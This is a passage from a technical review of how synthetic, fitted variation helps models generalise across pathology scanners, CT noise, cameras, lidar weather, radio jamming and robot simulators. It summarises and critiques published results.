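|---|---|---|---|---|---|
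| Liver cancer, tissue types | 3 | 84.8 | 88.3 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| Liver cancer, cell types | 3 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| Prostate cancer, cell types | 1 | 51.5 | 57.0 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Fatty liver disease, cell types | 4 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 79.8 |

Averaged over all 11 combinations, scanner translation gained 5.7 points, measured stains 4.7 and colour calibration 1.7. Calibration may have helped least because it does not address staining. Although scanner translation gained the most, Gullapally and colleagues recommend measured stains first, because adding a new target takes one slide instead of a new CycleGAN.

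Their baseline is good because it already had hand-set colour changes. However, the study tests unsupervised domain adaptation rather than generalisation to a held-out real domain. The test slides were new, but every test laboratory and every test scanner had contributed other slides to the stain library. The liver tissue model's largest gain, from 77.8 to 88.6 with measured stains, was on slides that laboratory 7 had scanned with a Pannoramic Scan II, and the translator for that scanner had trained on slides from laboratory 7. The results are still fairly encouraging for a hospital that can send some unlabelled slides in advance.

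Some of the improvement also has little to do with the new conditions. For fatty liver disease, scanner translation raised the score on the original conditions from 50.6 to 60.2, about twice the average gain on the new ones. But for prostate cancer, measured stains lowered the score on the original conditions from 64.8 to 61.5. Each result seems to come from a single trained model, and the confidence intervals account only for the sampling of annotations, so differences of a point or two between the generators may be due to chance.

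Huo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, report an even larger gain for a model that grades prostate cancer. They trained it on images from one make of scanner and tested it on images from five others, where the average F1 score rose from 0.73 to 0.88. They randomly varied the images' colours during training but also converted images from different scanners to a standard appearance, so the result doesn't show what the colour changes would have achieved alone. The score of 0.88 is also higher than the 0.80 on the original scanner, so the two sets of test images were probably not equally difficult.

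### Generated variation, tested on real pairs

*SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates training and test data more cleanly. The researchers digitised 48 slides on five scanners and took ten matching regions from each slide, giving 480 tissue regions with five images apiece. They used these matched images only for testing. Their network learned to outline cancer and the tissue around it from other slides, which were scanned on only two of the five scanners.

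For each pair of scanners, they measured how well the network's outlines of the same tissue overlapped, again with the Dice score. They report the average over the ten pairs and the result for the worst pair. They tried three generators:

- Colour jitter, which changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random.
- RandStainNA, the method of Shen and colleagues, which fits its range to the colour statistics of images.
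- FDA, which uses a Fourier transform to exchange broad colour and shading between training images while keeping their outlines.

They also tested a change to the training objective, which they call SimCons. Ordinary augmentation asks the network to be right on altered images, but doesn't directly penalise it for giving two different answers for the same tissue. SimCons adds a term for that:

loss = error(F(x), y) + λ · disagreement(F(x), F(x̃))

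Here F(x) is the network's output for the original image, y is the correct outline, x̃ is the altered image and λ sets the weight of the second term.

| Training | Agreement, average pair (%) | Agreement, worst pair (%) | Accuracy on the two training scanners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour variation | 84.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Colour jitter | 86.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| RandStainNA | 88.5 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
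| FDA | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Colour jitter with SimCons | 89.6 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| RandStainNA with SimCons | 90.2 | 84.9 | 81.8 |
| FDA with SimCons | 90.3 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

RandStainNA's fitted range beat colour jitter by 1.7 points on the average pair and 3.3 on the worst. With SimCons, these advantages shrank to 0.6 and 1.0. Colour jitter with SimCons also beat both other generators without it, so how the network used the variation mattered at least as much as where the range came from.

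A network can be perfectly consistent across scanners and still be inaccurate, for example if it outlines nothing on any of them. Ryu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when λ was above 0.3, which they attribute to trivial but consistent answers. The study shows that generated variation makes outlines more consistent when three of the five scanners are new. But accuracy was measured only on slides from the two training scanners, so the study doesn't show whether the outlines on the other three became more accurate.

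The pairs also help measure the differences between scanners. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colour statistics of all the images without matching them, the five scanners overlapped so much that they looked alike. When they subtracted each region's statistics on the Leica AT2, the other scanners separated clearly, except for the GT450, which Leica also makes. Developers who fit a range to unmatched collections could easily miss a scanner difference of this size among the differences between tissues.

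### Foundation models and real pairs

A generator is less convenient for developers who start from a foundation model, because they usually run the model once per slide and store the features. A stain transform has to act on the image itself, so every altered copy has to go through this very large model again.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, worked on the features instead, using real scans. They used 323 lung cancer specimens digitised on six scanners, and predicted from each slide whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. To measure scanner sensitivity, they divided the standard deviation of the classifier's raw score across the scanners by the absolute value of the average score. For five foundation models, this coefficient of variation was between 0.32 and 0.45.

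Their remedy, ScanGen, is a small network between the foundation model and the classifier. Training pulls together the features of the same specimen scanned on two scanners and pushes apart the features of different specimens scanned on the same scanner. Training used 54 of the specimens, and the final test used 224 others.

The coefficient fell for all five models, from 0.389 to 0.121 for Phikon but only from 0.450 to 0.414 for Gigapath. Adding the same amount to every score would change the coefficient without making the scanners agree any better, so it is reassuring that the AUC for the mutation also rose, by between 0.011 and 0.034.

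The same six scanners appear in training and in the main test, so these results are about known scanners. Carloni and colleagues also trained ScanGen on fewer scanners and tested it on all six. Training on three scanners reduced the coefficient by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The least useful combinations most often included both the AT2 and the GT450. This fits the overlap between those two scanners in SCORPION, and is a practical reason to count scanner types rather than scanner models when deciding how many have been measured.

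Two studies from 2026 changed the foundation models themselves, so other developers can reuse the resulting models for any task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* introduces SPECTRA, a method that also uses real scans. It takes 900 locations in PLISM's tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each tile in one combination, the network has to pick out the tile from the same location among the 900 in the other. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the network can't find the match by recognising either. The number of parameters trained is less than 5% of the number in the model, and training took only 100 to 200 steps.

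The researchers tested seven foundation models on tissue that had appeared in training, but with a stain, a scanner or both that had not. All seven became much better at picking the matching tile from 256. Accuracy rose from 75–98% to at least 99% when the two images differed only in scanner, and from 56–83% to 88–93% when they differed only in stain.

The study also used PathoROB, the benchmark with which Kömen and colleagues compared foundation models across 34 medical centres. Its robustness index looks at the images whose features are most similar to those of a given image. It counts neighbours of the same tissue class from another centre (SO) and neighbours of another class from the same centre (OS):

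robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

An index of 1 means that tissue class always outweighs the centre, and 0 means the reverse. With SPECTRA, the index rose for all seven models, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training.

Better evidence comes from benchmarks that weren't used to make that decision. Over 38 slide classification tasks, the average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. But one tile classification test got worse in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average, and the predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven models. The models may have lost either a shortcut that had inflated their scores or useful biological information, and the experiments can't show which.

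*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, by researchers at the company Waiv, reports similar gains for ten foundation models. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81, while GenBio-PathFM, initially the most robust, went from 0.89 to 0.92. The paper also reports a 43% improvement in performance, but this figure is based on rankings. The underlying scores improved much less. For example, the average over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

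Waiv's paper gives neither the training data nor the objective for its fine-tuning. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it used generated variation, real pairs or both, so the result can't count as evidence for a generator. SPECTRA, which used public real pairs, did about as well on the five models that both studies tested, reaching an index between 0.84 and 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for Waiv's method.

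For developers who start from a foundation model, these results weaken the case for using a generator. A real pair of images of the same tissue includes every difference between the two scanners, including the sharpening and compression that a stain equation leaves out. The pairs don't need diagnoses, and the PLISM pairs are free. A generator fitted to PLISM would be based on the same seven scanners but would reproduce their effects less exactly.

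A generator could still help, because it can produce stain strengths between and beyond the 13 recipes in PLISM, and it can alter the task's own labelled slides. It is unknown whether this would add anything to the real pairs, since none of these studies trained the same foundation model both ways and tested it on the same unseen scanners. That experiment would take fairly little compute, given how few steps SPECTRA needed.

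### Simulated noise in CT

Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, report a failure, though mostly a failure of noise removal. They worked with CT scans of stroke patients and classified each slice by whether it showed damaged or threatened brain tissue. Their generator replaces each pixel's brightness I, between 0 and 1, with

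I′ = Poisson(λI) / λ

so that a smaller λ gives more noise. At a brightness of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.71 when λ is 1 and 0.11 when λ is 40. They chose five values of λ without fitting them to any scanner. Real CT noise is also correlated between neighbouring pixels, because the scanner reconstructs each slice from many projections, while this noise is independent at every pixel.

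The study compared two pathways. One gave the noisy slice directly to an existing classifier, and the other passed it through a denoising network before giving it to the same classifier. The external test used 52 patients from a different dataset and measured average precision, for which guessing gives about 0.33.

| Outside test images | Direct classification | Denoising, then classification |
|---|---|---|
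| Original scans, no added noise | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| λ = 1 (most noise) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| λ = 5 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| λ = 10 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| λ = 20 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| λ = 40 (least noise) | 0.54 | 0.32 |

Denoising made a small and uncertain difference at the highest noise level and clearly worsened results at the other four. Direct classification was no better than guessing on the original scans but did better on the noisy versions. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, both pathways classified every slice in this dataset as negative.

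Ghosal and colleagues don't establish a cause, and the records of how the two networks were trained are lost. The classifier may have learned from noisy images and come to depend on the noise, which would fit the table. Clean scans would then be unfamiliar to it, and a denoiser that worked well would make noisy images unfamiliar too. The scores after denoising at λ = 20 and 40 are indeed almost the same as those on the original scans.

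They then trained new networks on noisy slices from the first dataset. Direct classification had an average precision of 0.861, compared with 0.840 for a denoiser and classifier trained together, and 0.856 when the denoiser also had to preserve the edges of the damaged area. With only ten test patients, none of the differences was clear. The direct classifier's average precision stayed between 0.857 and 0.863 across the five noise levels, but it had trained on the same levels. No network trained on clean slices alone, and no test used scans with real low-dose noise, so the study doesn't show whether training on simulated noise helps on a noisier scanner.

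## Does it work for cameras, weather and radio sensors?

Outside medicine, training on fitted variation has helped models handle new camera settings, fog and radio interference. However, most of the studies tested their models on the same hardware they had measured. Only the radio study tested its fit on devices left out of calibration, where it failed.

### New settings on a known camera

A camera can compensate for dim light by keeping the shutter open longer, widening the aperture or raising the ISO, which amplifies the sensor's signal. Each affects the picture differently. For example, a high ISO adds noise, and a long exposure can turn bright areas plain white.

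*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a test set containing real examples of these effects. It consists of photographs of 2,000 ordinary images displayed on a monitor, taken with the room lights on and off. Half of the images were photographed at every combination of four ISO values, four shutter speeds and four apertures, which gives 128 conditions across the two lighting states. The other half were photographed with three values of each setting, which gives 54.

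In *ImageNet-sES*, Kim, Baek and Kim (2026) trained a separate CycleGAN for each of the 128 conditions. They trained each one on 200 ordinary images and 200 photographs of the monitor, known as recaptures. They then used the CycleGANs to turn 800 other images into 102,400 artificial recaptures.

To test whether the generated recaptures were useful, the researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on 800 images from 200 classes. In some versions, they replaced half of these images with real or generated recaptures. They tested every version on real recaptures of new images under the other 54 conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

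| Augmentation | Recaptures in training | Ordinary images | ImageNet-C | Real recaptures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | None | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Cropping and flipping | Generated | 85.8 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Cropping and flipping | Real | 85.7 | 51.9 | 55.5 |
| Colour changes added | None | 85.8 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Colour changes added | Generated | 85.2 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| Colour changes added | Real | 85.3 | 51.5 | 53.9 |
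| DeepAugment and AugMix also added | None | 85.6 | 57.9 | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix also added | Generated | 85.3 | 58.1 | 53.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix also added | Real | 84.4 | 58.4 | 54.6 |

With the same augmentation, training on generated recaptures raised accuracy on real recaptures by 4.1 to 5.1 points, about as much as training on real recaptures did (4.0 to 5.8 points). Kim and colleagues also report a benefit on ImageNet-C, a set of computer-made corruptions, but most of it comes from the augmentation. Generated recaptures add at most 0.2 points there when the augmentation is the same.

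DeepAugment and AugMix had the opposite effect, adding 6.6 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on real recaptures. A developer who chose augmentations by their ImageNet-C scores would therefore have picked this pair.

None of the 54 test conditions was among the 128 used for fitting, and no ISO value or shutter speed appears in both sets. But the two sets share two apertures and both lighting conditions, and most of the other test values lie between fitted ones. Only the highest test ISO, 16,000, is outside the fitted range, which ends at 12,800. The test therefore shows that the method works for new settings and new images from the same camera, but it did not include a new camera.

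The generators also needed 25,600 real recaptures, 200 in each of 128 conditions, while the networks that trained on real recaptures used about 400 at a time. Kim and colleagues don't report what a network would achieve by training directly on all 25,600. The generators are more useful for images that nobody has photographed under these conditions. Kim and colleagues applied them to another dataset, CIFAR-100, but could test the results only on computer-made corruptions. Accuracy on these rose by 1.6 and 1.0 points with the two milder kinds of augmentation and fell by 0.9 with the strongest.

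The gains were similar but smaller on ImageNet-ES Diverse, a harder test set from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025). It uses printed pictures instead of pictures on a monitor and has six lighting conditions instead of two, as *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains. Accuracy was about 12% without recaptures in training, 16% to 17% with generated ones and 17% to 18% with real ones.

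A related experiment suggests how much a fitted generator could improve on hand-set augmentation. In *SenseShift6D*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained three models to find the position and orientation (pose) of household objects. They photographed the objects with one camera under many combinations of exposure, gain (electronic amplification) and lighting. The test used exposures and gains between those in the training photographs. The table gives the percentage of poses with an average error below 5% of the object's diameter, at randomly chosen test settings.

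| Model | Default photographs | With hand-set augmentation | With real varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraPose | 41.3 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| GDRNPP | 42.1 | 57.0 | 78.4 |
| HiPose | 52.9 | 83.2 | 94.1 |

Hand-set augmentation produced 41% to 74% of the improvement from real variation. Han and colleagues didn't train a generator, so it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement a generator could recover. The set of real varied photographs was also larger, which may explain part of its advantage. Training on real variation reduced ZebraPose's accuracy at the camera's default settings from 91.2% to 85.1%.

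### A physical model of fog

A lidar sensor sends out pulses of light and calculates an object's distance from the time the reflected light takes to return. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) turned clear-weather recordings into foggy ones by calculating, for each recorded point, what the sensor would have received in fog.

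Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If an object at distance R₀ returned an echo of strength i in clear weather, its echo in fog is

i_object = i · exp(−2αR₀)

where α depends on the density of the fog. When visibility is about 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre, so the echo from an object 30 metres away has only exp(−3.6), or 2.7%, of its original strength. When visibility is 300 metres, α is 0.01 and 55% of the strength remains.

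The droplets also reflect some light themselves. Nearby droplets return more of it, because light spreads out with distance and the fog in between weakens it. The generator adds up the light returning from the droplets along the pulse's path, repeats this at steps of 10 centimetres, and finds the distance at which the fog's echo would be strongest. It then compares this peak with the object's echo:

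- If the object's echo is at least as strong, the point stays where it is, with its strength reduced.
- If the fog's echo is stronger, the generator moves the point to the distance of the peak, multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2. Without the random factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the sensor.

Distant objects return weaker echoes, so the generator produces most of its false points where nothing solid is close by. Real fog produces the same pattern. In one recording, false points appear over open land on one side of the road but not in front of a hill on the other.

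Most of this generator comes from physics, and Hahner and colleagues set the range of fog densities by hand. During training, they drew α at random from six values, ranging from clear air to 50-metre visibility. They adjusted one constant, the reflectivity of objects, until the simulated strengths resembled those in real foggy recordings from the dataset they also tested on. Fitting one constant probably leaks very little information about the test data, but the test dataset was not completely separate from the fit.

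They trained five detectors and measured their average precision on 786 real scenes in dense fog. Average precision summarises how many of the real cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct (100 is perfect). For cars that were moderately hard to detect, the simulation raised it by 1.0 to 4.6 points. An earlier, cruder simulation based on measurements in a fog chamber had raised it by 0.6 to 3.5 points, so the more detailed physics added about one point at most.

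The detectors scored between 74 and 77 in clear weather, and between 35 and 46 in dense fog when trained without simulated fog. Training on simulated fog recovered only 3% to 13% of the difference. Some of the rest may be impossible to recover, because a detector cannot find a car that returns no echo. In light fog, the same training helped three detectors and slightly harmed the other two.

### Snow that makes cars easier to detect

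In 2022, Hahner and colleagues published a similar simulation for snow, which models how falling flakes block each beam. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) argue that such simulations leave out a more important effect, the snow that settles on cars.

They tested five detectors on real recordings from two winter driving datasets and found that accuracy tended to rise as the snow got heavier. In one of the datasets, WADS-3D, deleting the lidar points that came from falling flakes raised average precision by a mean of 6.7 points, so the flakes do interfere with detection. But accuracy still rose with heavier snow after those points were deleted. Cars in heavier snow had more lidar points on them (correlation 0.82), although they were not significantly closer to the sensor.

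Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes a car larger and gives it a matt white surface that scatters light back to the sensor, whereas smooth paint can deflect the beam elsewhere. They report that measurements of clean and snow-covered cars in a separate controlled study confirm both effects. In the road recordings, snowflakes close to a car may also have increased the number of points attributed to it.

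A generator that only adds falling flakes would make cars harder to detect as the snowfall increased, but on these roads they became easier to detect. More realistic flakes wouldn't correct this, because the generator leaves out whatever caused the difference, and fitting its existing settings more precisely can't add what is missing.

Newer generators try to learn such effects from real recordings. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines physics with learning because purely physical models tend to oversimplify the weather. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained a detector with generated snow and tested it on real snow recordings from the Canadian dataset CADC. Adding 2,000 generated snow scenes to 2,000 real snow scenes gave better results for every type of object than adding 2,000 clear scenes.

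Both mixtures included real snow from the dataset used for testing, so this result applies to supplementing existing snow recordings rather than replacing them. *WILD SAM* (2026) also combines simulated weather with real recordings from the target conditions, so it is a form of domain adaptation.

### Radio interference and automatic gain

A Wi-Fi receiver continually estimates how the radio channel changes the strength and phase of the signal in each of many narrow frequency bands. Software can use these estimates to detect a jammer, a device that transmits interference. Recording real jamming requires special equipment and permission, so researchers often add random noise to clean recordings instead.

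*CSI Simulation* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding noise to a finished recording works badly because it can't reproduce the effect of a receiver's automatic gain control, which turns down the amplification when the total incoming power rises. Suppose a jammer is three times as powerful as the signal. The total power is then four times that of the signal alone, so without gain control the recorded amplitude would double. A gain control that keeps the total constant halves everything, so the overall amplitude stays the same and the part due to the signal falls by half.

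Their generator learns the change from about 15 minutes of paired clean and jammed recordings. For each frequency band, it replaces a clean amplitude a with

a′ = F_jammed⁻¹(F_clean(a))

where F gives the share of recorded values below a given amplitude. For example, if 20 is the 90th percentile of the clean values and 14 is the 90th percentile of the jammed ones, 20 becomes 14. The generator then changes the order of the values in time so that the bands rise and fall together, as they do when the gain control adjusts all of them at once.

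This second step, the reordering, is essential for realism. It reduced the average distance between generated and real jammed recordings from 5.59, hardly better than the 5.87 for added noise, to 0.63. The amplitudes in each band were equally accurate with and without reordering, so the difference came from how the bands vary together.

Bouferroum and colleagues then trained five kinds of classifier on data from each generator and tested them on real jamming. The AUC column is an average over five receivers in a laboratory. The distance column comes from one receiver in a quieter room with stronger jamming, so the two are only roughly comparable.

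| Training data | Distance from real jamming | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 5.87 | 0.522 |
| Rescaled amplitudes with noise | 4.83 | 0.826 |
| Rescaled amplitudes with noise, reordered | 0.73 | 0.824 |
| Full fitted model | 0.63 | 0.904 |
| Real jamming | – | 0.967 |

The fitted model improved on guessing by 87% as much as real data did. Rescaling the amplitudes alone accounts for about four fifths of its advantage over added noise. Reordering the rescaled data greatly reduced the distance but didn't improve detection, probably because the classifiers used only the average amplitude of each band. A generator can therefore become much more realistic without improving results on the task.

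These AUC figures come from generators calibrated separately for each receiver. Receivers with their own calibration had distances between 1.11 and 1.27. When Bouferroum and colleagues applied a fit to a receiver left out of calibration, the distance rose to 5.82, which is higher than the 2.58 to 5.67 from added noise. They don't report the detection AUC for receivers left out of calibration. It may have fallen less than the distance suggests, because the distance depends mostly on correlations between bands, which the classifiers didn't use.

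They explain that the gain depends on the total power reaching the receiver, which varies with its position and orientation. All five receivers were the same model, so differences between manufacturers can't explain the failure. Even a receiver of the same model needs a new paired recording in a different position. That recording also contains real jamming, which developers could use to train a detector directly. The generator is more useful when they have many other clean recordings from the same position and want jammed versions of them.

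### Synthetic photographs of cowpea plants

In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026) fitted a generator without paired recordings. They wanted to detect flowers and pods in photographs of cowpeas, a bean crop, taken by a rover at two Californian sites, Davis and Kearney. A flower detector trained at Davis had an average precision of 51.7 at Kearney, compared with 76.3 when the training and test conditions matched.

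They rendered 1,000 images for each task from a 3D model of the plants, which supplied exact labels. They then altered properties such as exposure, white balance, noise and JPEG compression, because the renderings were too clean to resemble photographs. They searched for the ranges of these alterations that gave the smallest *Wasserstein distance* from unlabelled real photographs. For one measurement, such as brightness, on equal numbers of synthetic and real images, this distance is calculated by sorting both sets of values, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. If three synthetic images have brightness values of 100, 120 and 140, and three real ones have 90, 100 and 140, the distance is (10 + 20 + 0)/3 = 10.

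Fitting helped in some cases but not others. Kamangir and colleagues rendered each scene in two formats, a standard one with 256 brightness levels per colour and one that keeps the full range of brightness. Fitting reduced the measured distance from the real photographs by about a quarter in both. Without labelled target photographs, using fitted alterations instead of hand-set ones raised average precision from 12.2 to 15.3 for the full-range format but lowered it from 9.4 to 9.2 for the standard one. The full-range images produced better detectors even though they were further from the real photographs by this measure. When training included some labelled target photographs, the fitted ranges were significantly better than hand-set ones for flowers but not for pods.

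The largest gains came from combining synthetic images with a few labelled photographs of the target conditions. With one labelled photograph from Kearney, adding the fitted full-range synthetic images raised the average precision of pod detection from 8.9 to 35.4. With ten labelled photographs, adding synthetic images raised the average precision of flower detection from 42.9 to 56.4, higher than the 51.7 for the detector trained at Davis.

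That last comparison favours the synthetic images, because the Davis detector had no labelled photographs from Kearney. It would be fairer to add the same ten photographs to the Davis training set. The gains were also smaller when the target was the 2022 season. Even with ten labelled photographs, the best pod detector reached 35.2, compared with 50.2 for a detector trained on real photographs from 2023.

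The search for the best alterations used unlabelled photographs from two real domains, which appear to be the same two used for testing, so the test conditions were not fully unseen. Even the results without labelled photographs are therefore a form of unsupervised domain adaptation, and they don't show how well the detector would work in a field that contributed no photographs.

### When a fit carries over to another device

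A fit is more likely to transfer if the generator includes the cause of the change as a setting. The fog equation includes distance, so one value of α covers objects at every distance. The radio generator has no setting for received power. In the simplified example of gain control, jamming multiplies the signal's amplitude by

1/√(1 + J/S)

where J is the jammer's power at the receiver and S is the signal's. At one position, J/S might be 3 and the factor 0.5. At another, J/S might be 0.2 and the factor 0.91. A generator fitted at the first position would halve the signal at the second as well. If J/S were a setting, developers could measure it at several positions and fit a range, although with only five positions a sixth would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside the observed range. Bouferroum and colleagues didn't try this.

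Including the cause of a shift in the simulation is not always enough. Hahner and colleagues say their method can simulate fog for almost any lidar on the market, because its equations include the length of the pulse. But their sensor also adjusts its gain by an undisclosed method, and they imitated this by stretching the simulated signal strengths to fill the sensor's range. Other sensors may need a different correction, and they tested only one sensor.

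Synthetic variation fitted to one device can also work for others when the conditions it covers happen to include theirs. The camera translators in ImageNet-sES copy one camera at particular settings. A newer camera may produce much less noise at ISO 3,200, but its pictures at that setting could still resemble the copied camera's at ISO 800, which were also in the training data. This would not help with effects that the copied camera never produces, such as the heavy sharpening some phones apply.

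Before training, developers with several devices can fit the generator to each one separately to check whether a single fit would work for similar devices. If the fitted settings differ by no more than the measurement error, a single fit should work. If they differ by much more, a fit to one device describes mainly that device.

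## Does it work for robots and language assistants trained in simulators?

Several robots have learned tasks in simulators fitted to recordings of their own movements and then performed those tasks in the real world. There is much less evidence that fitting the simulator helps with a robot, floor or load absent from the recordings. For language assistants, researchers have built simulated users and compared them with real people, but mostly to test assistants rather than train them.

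### Errors accumulate when the generator responds

An image generator alters a recording once, and the classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. In a simulator, every action changes what happens next. If s_t is the state of a robot and its surroundings at step t, a_t is the robot's action, and ξ is the list of physical settings (such as masses, friction and motor strength), the simulator calculates

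s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ)

A *policy* is the rule that chooses the actions. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward.

A small error in f affects every later state. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of position error and multiplies the existing error by L. After 50 steps, the total is 50 mm if L is 1, but 209 mm if L is 1.05 and only 10 mm if L is 0.9. L is above 1 for a robot that has started to tip over, and a policy that can observe and correct its errors brings L below 1.

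In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded a humanoid robot's movements in one simulator and replayed the same commands in another. The average position error was 19.5 mm after a quarter of a second, 33.3 mm after half a second and 80.8 mm after one second. Fitting the second simulator's mass, balance and motor settings to the first simulator reduced the one-second error only to 77.6 mm. A developer who compared the simulators over just a quarter of a second would have thought them fairly similar.

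Training can also make a simulator's errors more harmful, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a reward, including movements that work only because the simulated physics is wrong. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a legged robot's movements. It predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the simulator used as the ground truth.

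### SimOpt: refitting the simulator between real trials

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, an algorithm that alternates between training in a simulator and short trials on a real robot. Its envelope is a normal distribution over the physical settings, and it repeats the following loop:

1. Train a policy in the simulator, with settings drawn at random from the current distribution.
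2. Run the policy on the real robot three times and record the movements.
3. Run the same policy in the simulator under thousands of different settings, and measure how far each simulated run is from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the settings with the smallest mismatch, and return to the first step.

The mismatch is

D = w₁ Σ |W(o_sim − o_real)| + w₂ Σ ‖W(o_sim − o_real)‖²

where o_sim and o_real are the simulated and real observations at the same moment, the sums run over time, and W sets the importance of each measurement. One of the tasks was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. There, the peg's position had 20 times the weight of the robot's joint angles.

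The algorithm limits each update by requiring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a measure of how much they differ, to be at most ε. For a single setting whose standard deviation σ stays the same, this divergence is (change in mean)²/(2σ²). With ε = 1, the value in the peg task, the mean can move by at most 1.4 standard deviations. Without a limit, the distribution could jump to settings the policy has never trained on, where the policy's behaviour would be a poor guide to whether those settings were right.

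In the peg task, the robot missed the hole at first and came closer after one round. After two rounds, which took six real runs, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. In the other task, a different robot arm had to open a cabinet drawer. Its gripper slipped open at first, but after one round and three real runs it opened the drawer in all 20 attempts.

The results are impressive for so few real runs, although 20 attempts leave some uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 68–99% for the peg and 83–100% for the drawer. Chebotar and colleagues describe how the unfitted policies failed but give no success rates for them, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

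The researchers also tested each policy on the robot and objects that had supplied the data for the fit. This matters because the fitted settings don't have to be physically correct. Chebotar and colleagues note that extra damping in the robot's joints can make up for an error in their compliance (how easily they give way). The two errors may no longer cancel out with a heavier drawer.

### BayesSim and DROPO: inferring settings from recordings

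In *BayesSim*, Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019) infer the distribution from real data without a series of gradual shifts. They draw many settings θ from a wide range, run the simulator with each, and summarise every run as a short list of statistics, x. A neural network then learns q(θ | x), the probability of each setting given the statistics. The network's output for the statistics of a real run becomes the envelope for training.

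This distribution can have several peaks. For example, when a cart balances a pole, a long, light pole can move in much the same way as a short, heavy one. BayesSim can represent both possibilities, whereas a single normal distribution would put most of its probability between them.

Ramos and colleagues tested BayesSim only in simulation, taking their "real" runs from simulators with known settings. Their experiments suggest that fitting is useful when a robot can't correct its errors as it acts. When a simulated arm could push an object repeatedly and correct its course, a policy trained on a wide, uniform range of friction did well. When the arm had only one chance to slide the object to a target, it couldn't correct for an error in the assumed friction. A policy trained that way then did badly, and one trained on the fitted distribution earned higher rewards near the true friction.

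Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, fit the distribution to recordings that developers collect in advance, for instance by guiding a robot arm by hand. For each recorded moment, DROPO puts the simulator into the real state, applies the real action under many different settings, and calculates the mean m and covariance C of the predicted next states. It then searches for the distribution of settings that makes the real next states most probable, assuming that they follow a normal distribution with mean m and covariance

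C + n·I

where n allows for sensor noise and I is the identity matrix. If n is too small, DROPO treats noise as variation in the physics and the envelope becomes too wide. If n is too large, the envelope shrinks to a single point. This is much the same problem as subtracting measurement error from the variance between scanners.

Tiboni and colleagues also explain why minimising the squared prediction error cannot produce a useful range. The average error over a range of settings is never lower than the error at the single best setting, so the error is minimised when the range shrinks to that setting. In their experiments, this happened with DROID, an earlier method based on squared error.

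DROPO needs less access to the robot than SimOpt because it never runs a half-trained policy on it. However, it must set the simulator to the recorded state. This would be hard with the soft rope in SimOpt's peg task, because the cameras couldn't track how the rope was bending.

Results on real robots were mixed. In one task, an arm used a hockey stick to hit a puck towards a target. DROPO and DROID both got the puck significantly closer than policies trained on uniform ranges, but did not differ significantly from each other. The arm couldn't correct the puck's path after hitting it, so Tiboni and colleagues suggest that training on a range added little.

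In the other task, an arm pushed a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other. The fit used one recording of about 13 seconds, and each trained policy had five attempts. DROPO consistently did better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform ranges, and got the box as close as 2 cm to the target. The comparison is a little unfair to BayesSim, which assumes that the policy behind the recording is known, because here a person guided the arm.

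Tiboni and colleagues argue that DROPO won because it combines an accurate fit with an appropriate amount of variation. Their fitted values don't support the second part very well. DROPO's distribution for the box's mass had an average of 1.065 kg and a standard deviation of only 0.13 grams, so it had almost shrunk to a point too. DROPO's averages also differed from DROID's. It placed the centre of mass 1.2 cm to one side of the middle, while DROID placed it 2.8 cm to the other. Better averages are a more likely reason for DROPO's success than a wider range.

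### Fitting motors and learning corrections

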